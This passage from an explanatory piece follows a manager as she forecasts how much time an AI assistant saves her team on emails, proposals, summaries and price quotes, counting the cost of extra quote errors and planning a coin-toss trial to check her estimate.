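- **Summaries.** Six British civil servants with Copilot summarised reports about 70% faster than colleagues without it, but that is very little evidence, so she writes 40%.
- **Price quotes.** A correct quote depends on a spreadsheet of past orders and on notes from phone calls, which sometimes contradict it. This looks like BCG's brand case, so she expects staff to work faster and make more mistakes.

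To turn the mistakes into time, she assumes that a quote takes 30 minutes by hand and 24 with AI, that 10% of quotes are wrong by hand and 20% with AI, and that repairing a wrong one takes two hours:

by hand: 30 + 0.10 × 120 = 42 minutes
with AI: 24 + 0.20 × 120 = 48 minutes

Each quote therefore takes 14% longer with AI, although timing only the work done at the desk would show a 20% saving. AI breaks even on time if 15% of its quotes are wrong. She is 80% sure that the error rate will be between 12% and 28%, which corresponds to a range from 9% less time per quote to 37% more.

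She assumes that people will use AI for 40% of most tasks, since in most kinds of work fewer than half of workers use it at all. The saving is the share of hours multiplied by the share done with AI and by the time cut.

| Task | Share of hours | Done with AI | Change in time with AI (80% range) | Chance it takes longer | Saving, share of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | 25% | 40% | −20% (−40% to 0%) | 10% | 2.0% |
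| Proposals | 20% | 40% | −25% (−55% to +5%) | 14% | 2.0% |
| Summaries | 10% | 50% | −40% (−65% to −15%) | 2% | 2.0% |
| Price quotes, with repairs | 15% | 40% | +14% (−9% to +37%) | 79% | −0.9% |
| Calls, meetings, other | 30% | 0% | none | none | 0% |
| Whole week | 100% | | | | 5.1% |

If her errors fit a bell curve, the chances in the fifth column follow from the ranges. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side, so emails, whose range ends at zero, have a 10% chance of taking longer with AI.

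The total saving is about two hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.4% more output per hour. If her errors on the four tasks are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the 80% range for the total is 1.5% to 8.8%. If they come from one mistaken belief about the tool, they add up, and the range is −1.9% to 12.2%. The chance that AI slows the team down overall is about 3% in the first case and 17% in the second. She should report the wider range, because nearly all of the error in the METR economists' average forecast was of the shared kind. Even that range assumes she is right about how often people will use AI. If they use it half as often, the saving halves.

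She also splits her forecast for emails by experience. Newer support agents gained far more from an AI assistant than experienced ones did, so she expects the four new people to save 35% of their time on emails and the other six to save 10%, an average of 20%.

The forecast is useful even before anyone tests it. The team writes about 86 quotes a week, 34 of them with AI, and the manager expects AI use to add three or four wrong quotes. If she tells staff to write quotes by hand, she avoids those errors, and the expected saving rises from 5.1% to 6.0% of the week.

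She may be wrong about the quotes, and she can find out fairly cheaply. For five weeks, a coin toss decides whether staff write each quote with AI or by hand. A senior colleague who doesn't know which method they used checks every quote before it goes to the customer, and staff record the minutes. A common rule for choosing a sample size is:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the average error rate (0.15) and *d* is the difference she wants to detect (0.10). The rule gives about 200 quotes for each method, which the team writes in just under five weeks. If the error rate with AI stays clearly below 15%, she was wrong to expect a loss and can allow AI for quotes.

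For the other tasks she can run the same coin toss and compare minutes. Even if she judged her uncertainty well, each of her four ranges has a one-in-five chance of missing the result, so one miss would not show that she judged it badly. Three would mean that her ranges were too narrow. When the firm changes models, she has to repeat the test on quotes, because a model that catches the contradictions in the phone notes could move quotes from her worst task to one of the better ones.
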